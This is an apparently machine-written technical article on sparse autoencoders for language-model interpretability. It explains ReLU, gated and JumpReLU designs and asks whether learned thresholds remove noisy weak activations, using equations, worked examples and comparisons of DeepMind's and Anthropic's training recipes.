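# Whether thresholded sparse autoencoders fix noisy weak activations

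## Sparse autoencoders and their weak activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to express those activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts. At every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The individual numbers seldom mean anything on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. Researchers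 use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property of the text, such as being in Arabic script, and for the autoencoder unit that responds to it. The problem with weak activations is a mismatch between the two, so they need separate names. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, and a feature is the property that the latent should track, though it may do so badly.

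Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select an output language, relies on them and describes the usual check on a latent, which is to look at the inputs that activate it most. This check covers only the latent's strongest activations. The same latent also activates weakly, often on far more passages, and its meaning there is much harder to determine. Several newer designs set some or all of these weak activations to zero. Whether that fixes the problem depends on what the weak activations are.

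### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector at one token. Every latent $i$ has an encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, which detects, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which reconstructs. The encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{w}_i$ and adds a learned bias. The result is the latent's pre-activation:

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$$

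In the original design an activation function called the ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero and passes positive ones unchanged, so the latent's activation is $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$. The decoder then adds up the decoder directions of all the latents that fired, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

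An SAE has many more latents than $\mathbf{x}$ has dimensions. Bricken's team mostly studied 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and went as high as 131,072. With so many directions to choose from, endless combinations would reproduce the same vector, and training has to favour the sparse ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic, minimised this loss:

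$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the activations and weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every decoder direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which studies false discoveries among latents, gives a simpler version that penalises only the sum of the activations.

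The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ is $a$ times a unit-length decoder direction, and only that direction's latent fires, with activation $f$. The loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is minimised at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage. The penalty therefore removes some weak activations, but it also reduces the strong ones by $\lambda/2$. In a full autoencoder, a linear encoder has to approximate this solution for thousands or millions of latents at once, and the ReLU lets through every pre-activation above zero, however small. This ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty is the baseline for all the later designs.

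Three numbers describe how such an autoencoder performs. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i > 0]\Big]$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

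Delta loss is the rise in the language model's own prediction loss when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ takes the place of $\mathbf{x}$ inside it:

$$\Delta = \text{Loss}(\text{model with } \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \text{Loss}(\text{model with } \mathbf{x})$$

FVU weights errors equally in every direction, while delta loss reflects only errors that affect how well the model predicts text, so the two metrics can give conflicting results. L0 counts active latents regardless of strength, so a latent that barely fires adds as much as one that fires strongly.

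Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had an L0 under 300, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of at most 0.35). Bricken and colleagues divided delta loss by the increase in loss from deleting the layer's activations altogether. This ratio was 21% for their main SAE, which means it preserved 79% of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

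Experiments on latents cannot examine whatever the reconstruction misses, a limitation that *Language Defaults Before Content* acknowledges in its own analysis. When a threshold deletes a weak activation, whatever that activation contributed becomes part of the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret, unless another latent captures it.

### How researchers explain a latent and score the explanation

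Trained latents have no labels, so each one needs a description based on where it fires. With millions of latents to describe, researchers now usually use a language model to write the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed, and had it write a short description. They put the cost at about $200 per million latents.

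The choice of those 40 passages affects the explainer's description, so weak activations cause problems even before scoring. When the researchers gave the explainer only the strongest examples, it tended to write concise, specific descriptions that fitted the strong activations but missed the weaker ones. When they drew examples evenly from the activation deciles (tenths of the latent's nonzero activations, ordered by strength), the description could become too broad to be informative.

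An explanation score measures how well the description predicts the latent's behaviour. In the older method, simulation, a language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and it depends heavily on the choice of passages. Evaluators often mix the latent's strongest passages with random text. Since a sparse latent doesn't fire on most random text, this mostly tests whether the description can distinguish a large activation from zero. To address this, Bricken and colleagues drew half of their test passages from across the whole range of activation strengths.

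Detection is a less demanding test. The scoring model gets the description and a passage, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage, without having to identify the token. Some passages are ones where the latent is silent, so the test penalises descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. Fuzzing also tests the description at the level of tokens. Each passage has certain tokens highlighted, and the scoring model judges whether the latent fires on them. A description that names a common token but not the context in which it matters can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so there is reason to run both. Of the newer scores in the pipeline, fuzzing agrees best with simulation.

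Paulo and colleagues defend the yes-or-no approach by arguing that a latent is inactive almost everywhere, so most of its variance comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly. That is reasonable, but it changes how much weak activations affect the score. A correlation depends mostly on the large values, whereas a yes-or-no test counts a barely active passage as much as a maximal one, provided the sample contains it. A latent with clear strong activations and noisy weak ones can therefore have a good correlation score but a mediocre yes-or-no score. Switching off those noisy activations would then raise the yes-or-no score even if the strong ones stayed the same.

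### Specificity falls with activation strength

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used plain ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer language model and found that latents become less specific as they fire more weakly. One latent responded to Arabic script, which a program can detect because it occupies known blocks of Unicode. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 98% where the activation was above 5 and 25% where the latent was barely active.

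That 25% is some 190 times the base rate, so even the faintest activations were considerable evidence for Arabic. It is still poor, since three firings in four were on the wrong text, and people tend to quote it as a failure. The team also trained a second model from a different random seed, trained an SAE on it, and found a matching Arabic latent whose weak activations were more specific to Arabic. The wrong firings therefore seem to depend partly on the particular model or dictionary, and not only on the nature of Arabic text.

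Some apparent errors in weak activations came from the test used to check them. A latent for DNA sequences also looked unreliable at low strengths when the researchers compared it with a simple test for strings of A, T, C and G. They then read a sample of the cases where the test and the latent disagreed. In all but two, the latent was right, because the passage contained DNA with a space or a missing base that the test rejected. The latent even fired on the prefix 5'- that comes before a sequence, and switching it off there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

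One of the researchers scored 412 slices of activation range from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. Each slice covered one of 11 equal steps between zero and the maximum activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but higher slices fitted the proposed meaning better than lower ones. The scores rest on one person's judgement, though *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from a month earlier, describes a similar pattern in a latent that fired mostly on apostrophes, and did so more consistently at higher activations.

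Script and DNA are easy for a program to recognise. Most of what a large model represents is not, and so Templeton and colleagues, in the Claude 3 Sonnet study the following year, had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, do the checking. It read roughly 1,000 firings for each of four latents and graded how well the latent's description matched the text:

- 0: the description is irrelevant throughout the passage
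- 1: it relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text
- 2: it relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the context around it
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text

The team then plotted the grades against activation strength. For the famous "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments, and their grades were lower. The other three latents, for brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, showed the same pattern. Some weak activations were still recognisably, if distantly, related to the latent's concept. For example, the transit latent activated weakly on assembly instructions about which through-hole to use for which part.

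The researchers were not very concerned about this, because they expected very weak activations to mean little. They observed that rounding activations below a cutoff to zero can improve specificity at the weak end without substantially increasing reconstruction error. They gave no numbers, but this observation summarises the case for thresholds. They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so getting those right matters most.

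Two readers of the study had more doubts. One looked at the plots and would trust only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the scale, noting that few firings are that strong and that a grade of 1 is already a low bar. The other, AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimated by eye that the "Golden Gate Bridge" label fits less than 10% of that latent's firings. By Anthropic's rubric, the text at the median firing was unrelated to the bridge. He objected to naming the latent after its top examples.

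The 10% is a guess from a graph of one latent. But Anthropic had chosen that latent for its straightforward meaning, so there is little reason to expect a random one to do better. He also pointed out that the way Anthropic displayed examples makes latents look cleaner than they are. Anthropic divided the activation range into slices of equal width, which gives the top of the range as much space on the page as the bottom, although the bottom may hold most of the firings. Deciles, with an equal number of firings in each, would show the imbalance.

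Whether to weight firings by their effect, as Anthropic did, or count them, as the critics did, depends on the use. Strong activations are what matter to someone who wants to turn a latent up and watch the model change. AIZI instead considered an alarm that shuts a system down when its "code error" latent fires. Such an alarm would go off constantly on text without any code errors. Setting it to respond only to strong activations would help, but it would then miss some real errors. Any threshold involves the same tradeoff between false positives (firings where the feature is absent) and missed instances (tokens where the feature is present but the latent does not fire). In the discussion under the post, one participant suggested pretending that the latent exists only above about half of its maximum. Another agreed that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing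 large ones, but added that it still does some harm.

All this concerns an autoencoder design that researchers have since revised many times, but the complaint persists. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) opens with the observation that many latents are interpretable only at high activation strengths.

### Three causes of a weak activation

Both Anthropic studies offered explanations for the vagueness at the weak end, and most of them come down to three causes.

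The first is overlap between directions. If $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of feature directions $\mathbf{v}_j$, each present with strength $a_j$, the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

$$z_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j) + b_i$$

The latent should respond only to $a_i$, but a space with more features than dimensions cannot have all its directions at right angles. Some of the products in the sum are therefore nonzero, and other features affect the pre-activation. A slightly wrong encoder direction increases this interference. Suppose an encoder direction of length one leans 10 degrees away from its own feature towards an unrelated one, and there is no bias. A full-strength instance of its own feature then gives a pre-activation of 0.98, and a full-strength instance of the other feature gives 0.17. The latent's strong activations come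 from its own feature, while many of its weak ones come from text containing the other. Bricken and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they suggested that a latent at a slight angle to the ideal one would behave inconsistently at low activations.

A weak activation can also be a real but faint instance of the feature, where $a_i$ itself is small. The strength may represent the model's confidence that the property is present, or the passage may be a marginal case, as Alcatraz would be for a latent that tracks San Francisco landmarks and responds most strongly to the bridge. The autoencoder is working correctly in these cases. If the score is low, the description may be too narrow because somebody wrote it from the top examples.

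Weak activations can also reflect a second meaning. A latent may respond strongly to one property and weakly to another, unrelated one, in which case its weak activations consistently track something that the label leaves out. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of the low activations in their own SAE were of this kind. A second meaning differs from overlap in degree, since in both cases $\mathbf{w}_i$ has a nonzero product with another feature's direction. With overlap, though, the leak is incidental and the other feature normally has its own latent, while a second meaning may not be represented by any other latent in the dictionary. A commenter under AIZI's post raised the possibility that deception, for example, might be present only as weak activations of several latents with other labels, which become significant when they occur together.

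A threshold acts only on an activation's size, so it can't directly distinguish these three causes. Suppose that on a latent with a maximum of 1, leakage reaches 0.17, a faint real instance fires at 0.15, and a second meaning fires at 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 removes the leakage and the real instance but keeps the second meaning. A threshold of 0.5 also removes the second meaning, along with every real instance below 0.5. On a latent where all the leakage is weaker than all the real instances, thresholding could remove the leakage with almost no loss. Measurements on SAEs trained on actual language models are therefore needed to determine which of the three causes a threshold mostly removes, and the answer may depend on how the threshold is set.

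## How gated and JumpReLU autoencoders set a threshold for each feature

The L1 penalty of a ReLU autoencoder already acts as a kind of threshold, but it also changes every activation above that threshold. This is easiest to see when the decoder directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction. Ignoring the decoder's constant vector, the pre-activation $z_i$ is then exactly the amount of $\mathbf{d}_i$ in $\mathbf{x}$, and the reconstruction error contains a separate term $(z_i - f_i)^2$ for each latent. The best activation $f_i$ for one latent therefore doesn't depend on the others.

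### Soft and hard thresholds

With an L1 penalty, each latent's best activation is the shrunken value derived earlier:

$$f = \max(0,\; z - \lambda/2)$$

This is a soft threshold.

Now replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, a fixed cost $\lambda$ whenever the latent fires at all. If it fires, its size has no further effect on the penalty, so the best activation is $z$ itself and the total cost is $\lambda$. If it stays silent, the cost is the reconstruction error $z^2$. Hence

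$$f = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z^2 > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The L0 penalty gives a hard threshold at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. An L1 penalty of $\lambda = 1$ and an L0 penalty of $\lambda = 0.25$ both put the cutoff at 0.5, so either one sets a pre-activation of 0.4 to zero. The soft threshold from the L1 penalty also subtracts 0.5 from pre-activations above the cutoff, reducing 0.6 to 0.1 and 3 to 2.5, while the hard threshold leaves them unchanged.

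The L1 penalty on an activation of 0.05 is a hundredth of the penalty on an activation of 5, while the L0 penalty is the same for both. L1 therefore does little to discourage small false positives.

### Why lowering the bias is not enough

A ReLU latent's encoder bias works like a threshold. With a bias of −1, the latent fires only when the dot product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ exceeds 1. But the bias also reduces every nonzero activation by 1.

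*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with a toy example. When the feature is absent, interference from other features gives the dot product a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the feature is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The table shows what different encoders do with these numbers.

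| Encoder | Fires when the feature is absent | Silent when the feature is present | Output for dot products of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | 50% | 0% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 16% | 2% | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| ReLU, bias −1, output doubled | 16% | 2% | 1, 2, 3 |
| Separate threshold at 1 | 16% | 2% | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |

Lowering the bias removes two thirds of the false positives, but it also halves the typical true activation. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the differences between activations, so an activation of 1.5 comes out too low and one of 2.5 too high. Only a threshold separate from the bias removes the false positives without changing the true activations.

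The researchers suggested that ReLU autoencoders are so noisy near zero because a higher cutoff would distort the strong activations, while weak false positives add little to the L1 penalty. They suggested that training therefore settles on a cutoff that lets many false positives through, and gave the Arabic latent studied by Bricken and colleagues as an example. They hoped that a separate threshold would reduce the noise, but they warned that they had not tested the example empirically and that it "could be totally off".

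It generously assumes that the feature is present half the time, whereas most features of text are rare. If the feature were present on 1% of tokens, with the same two distributions, about 94% of the latent's firings above a threshold of 1 would be false. Even with the best possible threshold, around 2.4, roughly four in five would be false, and the latent would miss most of the true instances. For a rare feature, a threshold can clean up weak activations only if the interference is much smaller than a typical true activation.

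### The gated autoencoder

The gated autoencoder, which the same team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind introduced in that paper, separates the encoder's two jobs. A gate decides whether the latent fires, and a magnitude path decides how strongly:

$$g_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{mag}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\text{mag}}$$

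$$f_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0]\,\max(0, m_i)$$

Two full sets of encoder weights would make the autoencoder 50% larger, so the two paths share a direction and differ only in scale and bias, with $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{mag}} = e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{gate}}$. This adds two numbers per latent to an ordinary ReLU autoencoder.

The gate is hard to train because its output is a step. A small change in $g_i$ nearly always leaves the output at 0 or at 1, so the reconstruction error has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The loss works around this by using the positive part of $g_i$, before the step:

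$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(0, g_i) + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\max(0, \mathbf{g}))\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, applies only to the gate, so it doesn't directly reduce the magnitudes. On its own, this penalty would push every gate shut. The third term, an auxiliary loss, prevents this by requiring the positive gate values to produce a good reconstruction too, as if they were the activations of an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which it cannot change, so the shrunken gate values don't distort the real decoder. Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the computation in each training step.

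In the orthonormal dictionary, the last two terms are the same L1 problem as before, where $z$ is the amount of the latent's direction in $\mathbf{x}$. The solution is $\max(0, g) = \max(0, z - \lambda/2)$, so the gate opens at $\lambda/2$. The first term then trains the magnitude path to output $z$. The result is a hard threshold set by the L1 penalty. The gate values still shrink, but they no longer determine how strongly the latent fires.

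Experiments on a one-layer language model support this account. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary term update the decoder, performance fell. They also took a trained ReLU autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned new scales and biases for the magnitudes. That removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the gated design's improvement in reconstruction. Training with a gate therefore also changes which directions the autoencoder learns.

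A gated latent with shared weights is equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold. The gate opens when $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\text{gate}} > 0$. Multiply both sides by $e^{r_i}$ and add $b_i^{\text{mag}}$, and the condition becomes

$$m_i > \theta_i, \qquad \text{where } \theta_i = b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i}\, b_i^{\text{gate}}$$

The latent therefore outputs $m_i$ when $m_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$, and zero otherwise. If both paths have the same scale, a gate bias of −1 and a magnitude bias of 0 give $\theta_i = 1$, which is the separate threshold in the toy example.

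Because both paths depend on the same projection of $\mathbf{x}$, the gate, like any threshold, responds only to the activation's size. A gate with its own direction could in principle respond to other signs that the feature is present. The team tried untying the weights and found slightly worse performance, but they compared only sparsity and reconstruction, so the result doesn't show whether an independent gate would make the weak activations more meaningful.

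### JumpReLU: learning the threshold directly

If a gated latent amounts to a ReLU with a jump in it, the gate itself may be unnecessary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, removed it and trained the threshold directly. Their activation function, JumpReLU, is

$$f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

where $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and $\theta_i$ is a positive threshold that each latent learns for itself. They also replaced the L1 penalty with the L0 penalty it had stood in for:

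$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

This loss has no term that shrinks the activations, but on any single token, its gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 0.8 on some token and a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.51 changes neither the latent's output nor the penalty. The loss stays the same until the threshold passes 0.8, where it jumps.

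The average over all tokens does have a slope. If the threshold rises by a small amount $\delta$, the latent falls silent on a fraction $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations. Those tokens all had pre-activations almost exactly at the threshold. Let $\mathbf{r}_i$ be the reconstruction error vector on such a token with latent $i$ switched off. Then switching it off raises the squared error by

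$$I_i = \|\mathbf{r}_i\|_2^2 - \|\mathbf{r}_i - \theta_i \mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2 = 2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_i - \theta_i^2\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2$$

and saves $\lambda$ in penalty. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write $I_i$ as $2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$ and treat a latent exactly at its threshold as half on, which gives the same result.

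To use this gradient, they had to estimate it from a batch of tokens, few or none of which have a pre-activation exactly at the threshold. Their solution is a straight-through estimator, a method that keeps a step function in the forward computation but substitutes an artificial slope when computing gradients. The artificial slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \to -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta_i} \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

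The kernel $K$ is a function that decides how much each token counts. The team used a rectangle, which gives full weight to tokens whose pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and none to the rest. The parameter $\varepsilon$, the bandwidth, is the width of that window. The resulting gradient for a batch of $N$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \big(2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

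Suppose the dictionary is orthonormal, $\lambda = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.4, the bandwidth is 0.1, and four tokens have pre-activations of 0.1, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.9. Only 0.38 and 0.43 fall in the estimator's window between 0.35 and 0.45. At 0.38 the latent is inactive, which leaves an error of 0.38, and the token contributes $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.38 - 0.25 = 0.054$. At 0.43 the latent is active, no error remains, and the token contributes −0.25. Dividing the sum by $N\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives a gradient of −0.49, so gradient descent raises the threshold toward its best value here, $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

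A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few tokens contribute, while a wide one biases it by including tokens far from the threshold. The shape of the kernel seems to matter much less, since triangular, Gaussian and other common kernels gave similar results.

The L0 penalty trains nothing except the thresholds. The encoder weights, encoder biases and decoder learn only from the reconstruction error.

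### Where the threshold settles

Under the gradient above, a threshold rises while the activations just above it reduce the squared error by less than $\lambda$ on average, and falls while they reduce it by more. It settles where a marginal activation reduces the error by exactly $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] = \lambda$$

The threshold can also stop in a range where the latent has no pre-activations, because $p_i(\theta_i)$ is zero there. This is harmless if the range is a gap between noise and true instances, since any threshold in the gap separates them equally well.

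In the orthonormal dictionary, $I_i = \theta_i^2$, and the condition gives $\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda}$, the hard threshold from before, so every latent would have the same threshold. Real latents need different thresholds because their directions overlap, and the formula for $I_i$ shows the effect of this overlap.

Suppose leakage from another feature brings the pre-activation of a latent with a unit-length decoder direction to exactly $\theta$, and the other feature's own latent already reconstructs that feature fully. The first latent has no error left to correct, so $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_i = 0$ and $I_i = -\theta^2$, which means firing makes the reconstruction worse. For a faint true instance that no other latent covers, $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_i = \theta$ and $I_i = \theta^2$. If a quarter of the marginal activations are leakage and the rest are true instances, the average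 is $\theta^2/2$, and the threshold settles at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is 41% higher than without leakage. JumpReLU training therefore responds to one sort of noise, and it raises the threshold most for the latents with the most leakage.

This response has two limits. First, a higher threshold also removes true instances of the same strength. Even without leakage, $\lambda = 0.05$ gives a threshold of about 0.22, which removes a clear instance with a pre-activation of 0.2. Second, the calculation changes if the other feature has no latent of its own, because the error vector then still contains that feature. In that case $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_i$ is again $\theta$ and $I_i$ is again $\theta^2$, so the firing reduces the error exactly as much as a true instance would, although nobody reading the latent's description would expect it to fire there. The same is true when a latent fires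 on its second meaning.

The loss does not measure whether an activation is interpretable. A threshold trained on it therefore makes weak activations more interpretable only to the extent that the activations that barely help reconstruction are also the uninterpretable ones.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs better with wrong latents than with correct ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data from 50 known features, about 11 of them present at a time, and trained an autoencoder that could use only 5 latents per input on average. Its latents mixed correlated features together, and its mean squared error was 2.73. An autoencoder built from the true features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88, so training on reconstruction error would move away from the correct latents. The trained autoencoder selected its latents by rank rather than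 with learned thresholds, but the paper reports the same conclusions for JumpReLU. A large $\lambda$ is therefore not a safe way to remove weak activations, because it can leave too few latents active and make the latents themselves worse. The result doesn't show that every JumpReLU autoencoder mixes features, since it concerns only those with too few active latents.

### Two ways to train JumpReLU

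DeepMind's researchers described their method as easy to apply. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and found that the same starting values worked for models from one layer up to that size. Few latents were dead (almost never firing). One practitioner had more trouble, and reported needing about 2 billion tokens to train a JumpReLU autoencoder. For the first billion or so, L0 hardly fell, and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect. The same person never got the method to work on toy data.

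The starting values may explain much of this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and set both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 0.001. If 70 latents at right angles contributed equally to a vector of length 1, each would have an activation of about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.001 removes almost nothing at first. Training adjusts the logarithm of the threshold, and the optimiser, Adam, typically changes it by no more than about the learning rate per step. At their learning rate of 0.00007, moving a threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 takes about 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens, even if every step goes in the same direction. Many steps would be too noisy for that because the bandwidth is so narrow. A laboratory training on 8 billion tokens could easily overlook this delay, though it would ruin a shorter run.

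*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, follows DeepMind's procedure but starts with a threshold and a bandwidth of 1.0. With those values, JumpReLU autoencoders performed well and few latents died, so the trouble with toy data seems to come from the settings rather than the estimator.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed the recipe more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) kept the JumpReLU activation function and the estimator but replaced the L0 penalty with

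$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4\, f_i\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big)$$

The tanh function rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. For a decoder direction of length one, the penalty is $0.38\,\lambda_S$ for an activation of 0.1, $0.96\,\lambda_S$ for an activation of 0.5, and practically $\lambda_S$ for anything above 1. It therefore works much like an L1 penalty on very weak activations and like an L0 penalty on the rest, so it shrinks strong activations very little. Because it has a slope, it can also train the encoder and decoder, whereas DeepMind's penalty trains only the thresholds. The threshold condition for the average loss is the same, except that $\lambda_S \tanh(4\theta_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2)$ replaces $\lambda$. This penalty, too, depends only on the activation's size and not on its meaning.

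| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an active latent | $\lambda$ | $\lambda_S \tanh(4 f_i \Vert\mathbf{d}_i\Vert_2)$ |
| Parameters the penalty trains | thresholds | all |
| Penalty reaches full strength | after 10,000 steps | at the end of training |
| Typical length of $\mathbf{x}$ after rescaling | 1 | $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ dimensions |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | about 1.1 |
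| Bandwidth $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 | 2 |
| Extra term for silent latents | none | small penalty |

The thresholds and bandwidths in the table are on different scales. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, Anthropic's activation vectors have an average length of 64. After conversion to DeepMind's scale, Anthropic's starting threshold and bandwidth are still roughly ten to thirty times larger, depending on how one accounts for the length of the decoder directions. The larger bandwidth means more tokens fall within the window, and the higher starting thresholds have less far to move.

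Training also starts from a much denser state. Anthropic set the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the beginning, then increased the penalty from zero over the entire run. The team considered this starting point important for avoiding dead latents. A further term, the pre-act loss, applies a small penalty to latents that don't fire:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\; \theta_i - f_i)\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

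A silent latent has $f_i = 0$, so this formula, taken literally, can only lower its threshold or shorten its decoder direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted Anthropic's recipe for their JumpReLU experiments but replaced $f_i$ with the pre-activation $z_i$, which also trains the encoder to bring the latent closer to firing. Both versions make silent latents more likely to fire, whether or not their features are present. The term's weight has to be tiny ($\lambda_P$ is 0.000003, while $\lambda_S$ is around 10 or 20) because a sparse latent is silent on nearly every token.

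The practitioner who had struggled with DeepMind's version found this one much easier. Changing the penalty changed L0, as it does with an L1 autoencoder. Training took far fewer tokens, and the method worked on toy data. It is less clear which changes made the difference. Anthropic offered the recipe as a useful starting point and said it had not extensively tested the individual choices in it.

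DeepMind's approach is still used alongside Anthropic's. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers the Qwen3 language models, uses an L0 penalty, a learned threshold for each latent and a kernel bandwidth. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind modified the penalty for its later collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, using a quadratic L0 penalty and adding a second penalty to prevent latents from firing too often.

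*Jumping Ahead* had already described a quadratic penalty, for training an autoencoder to a chosen sparsity:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0(\mathbf{x})}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

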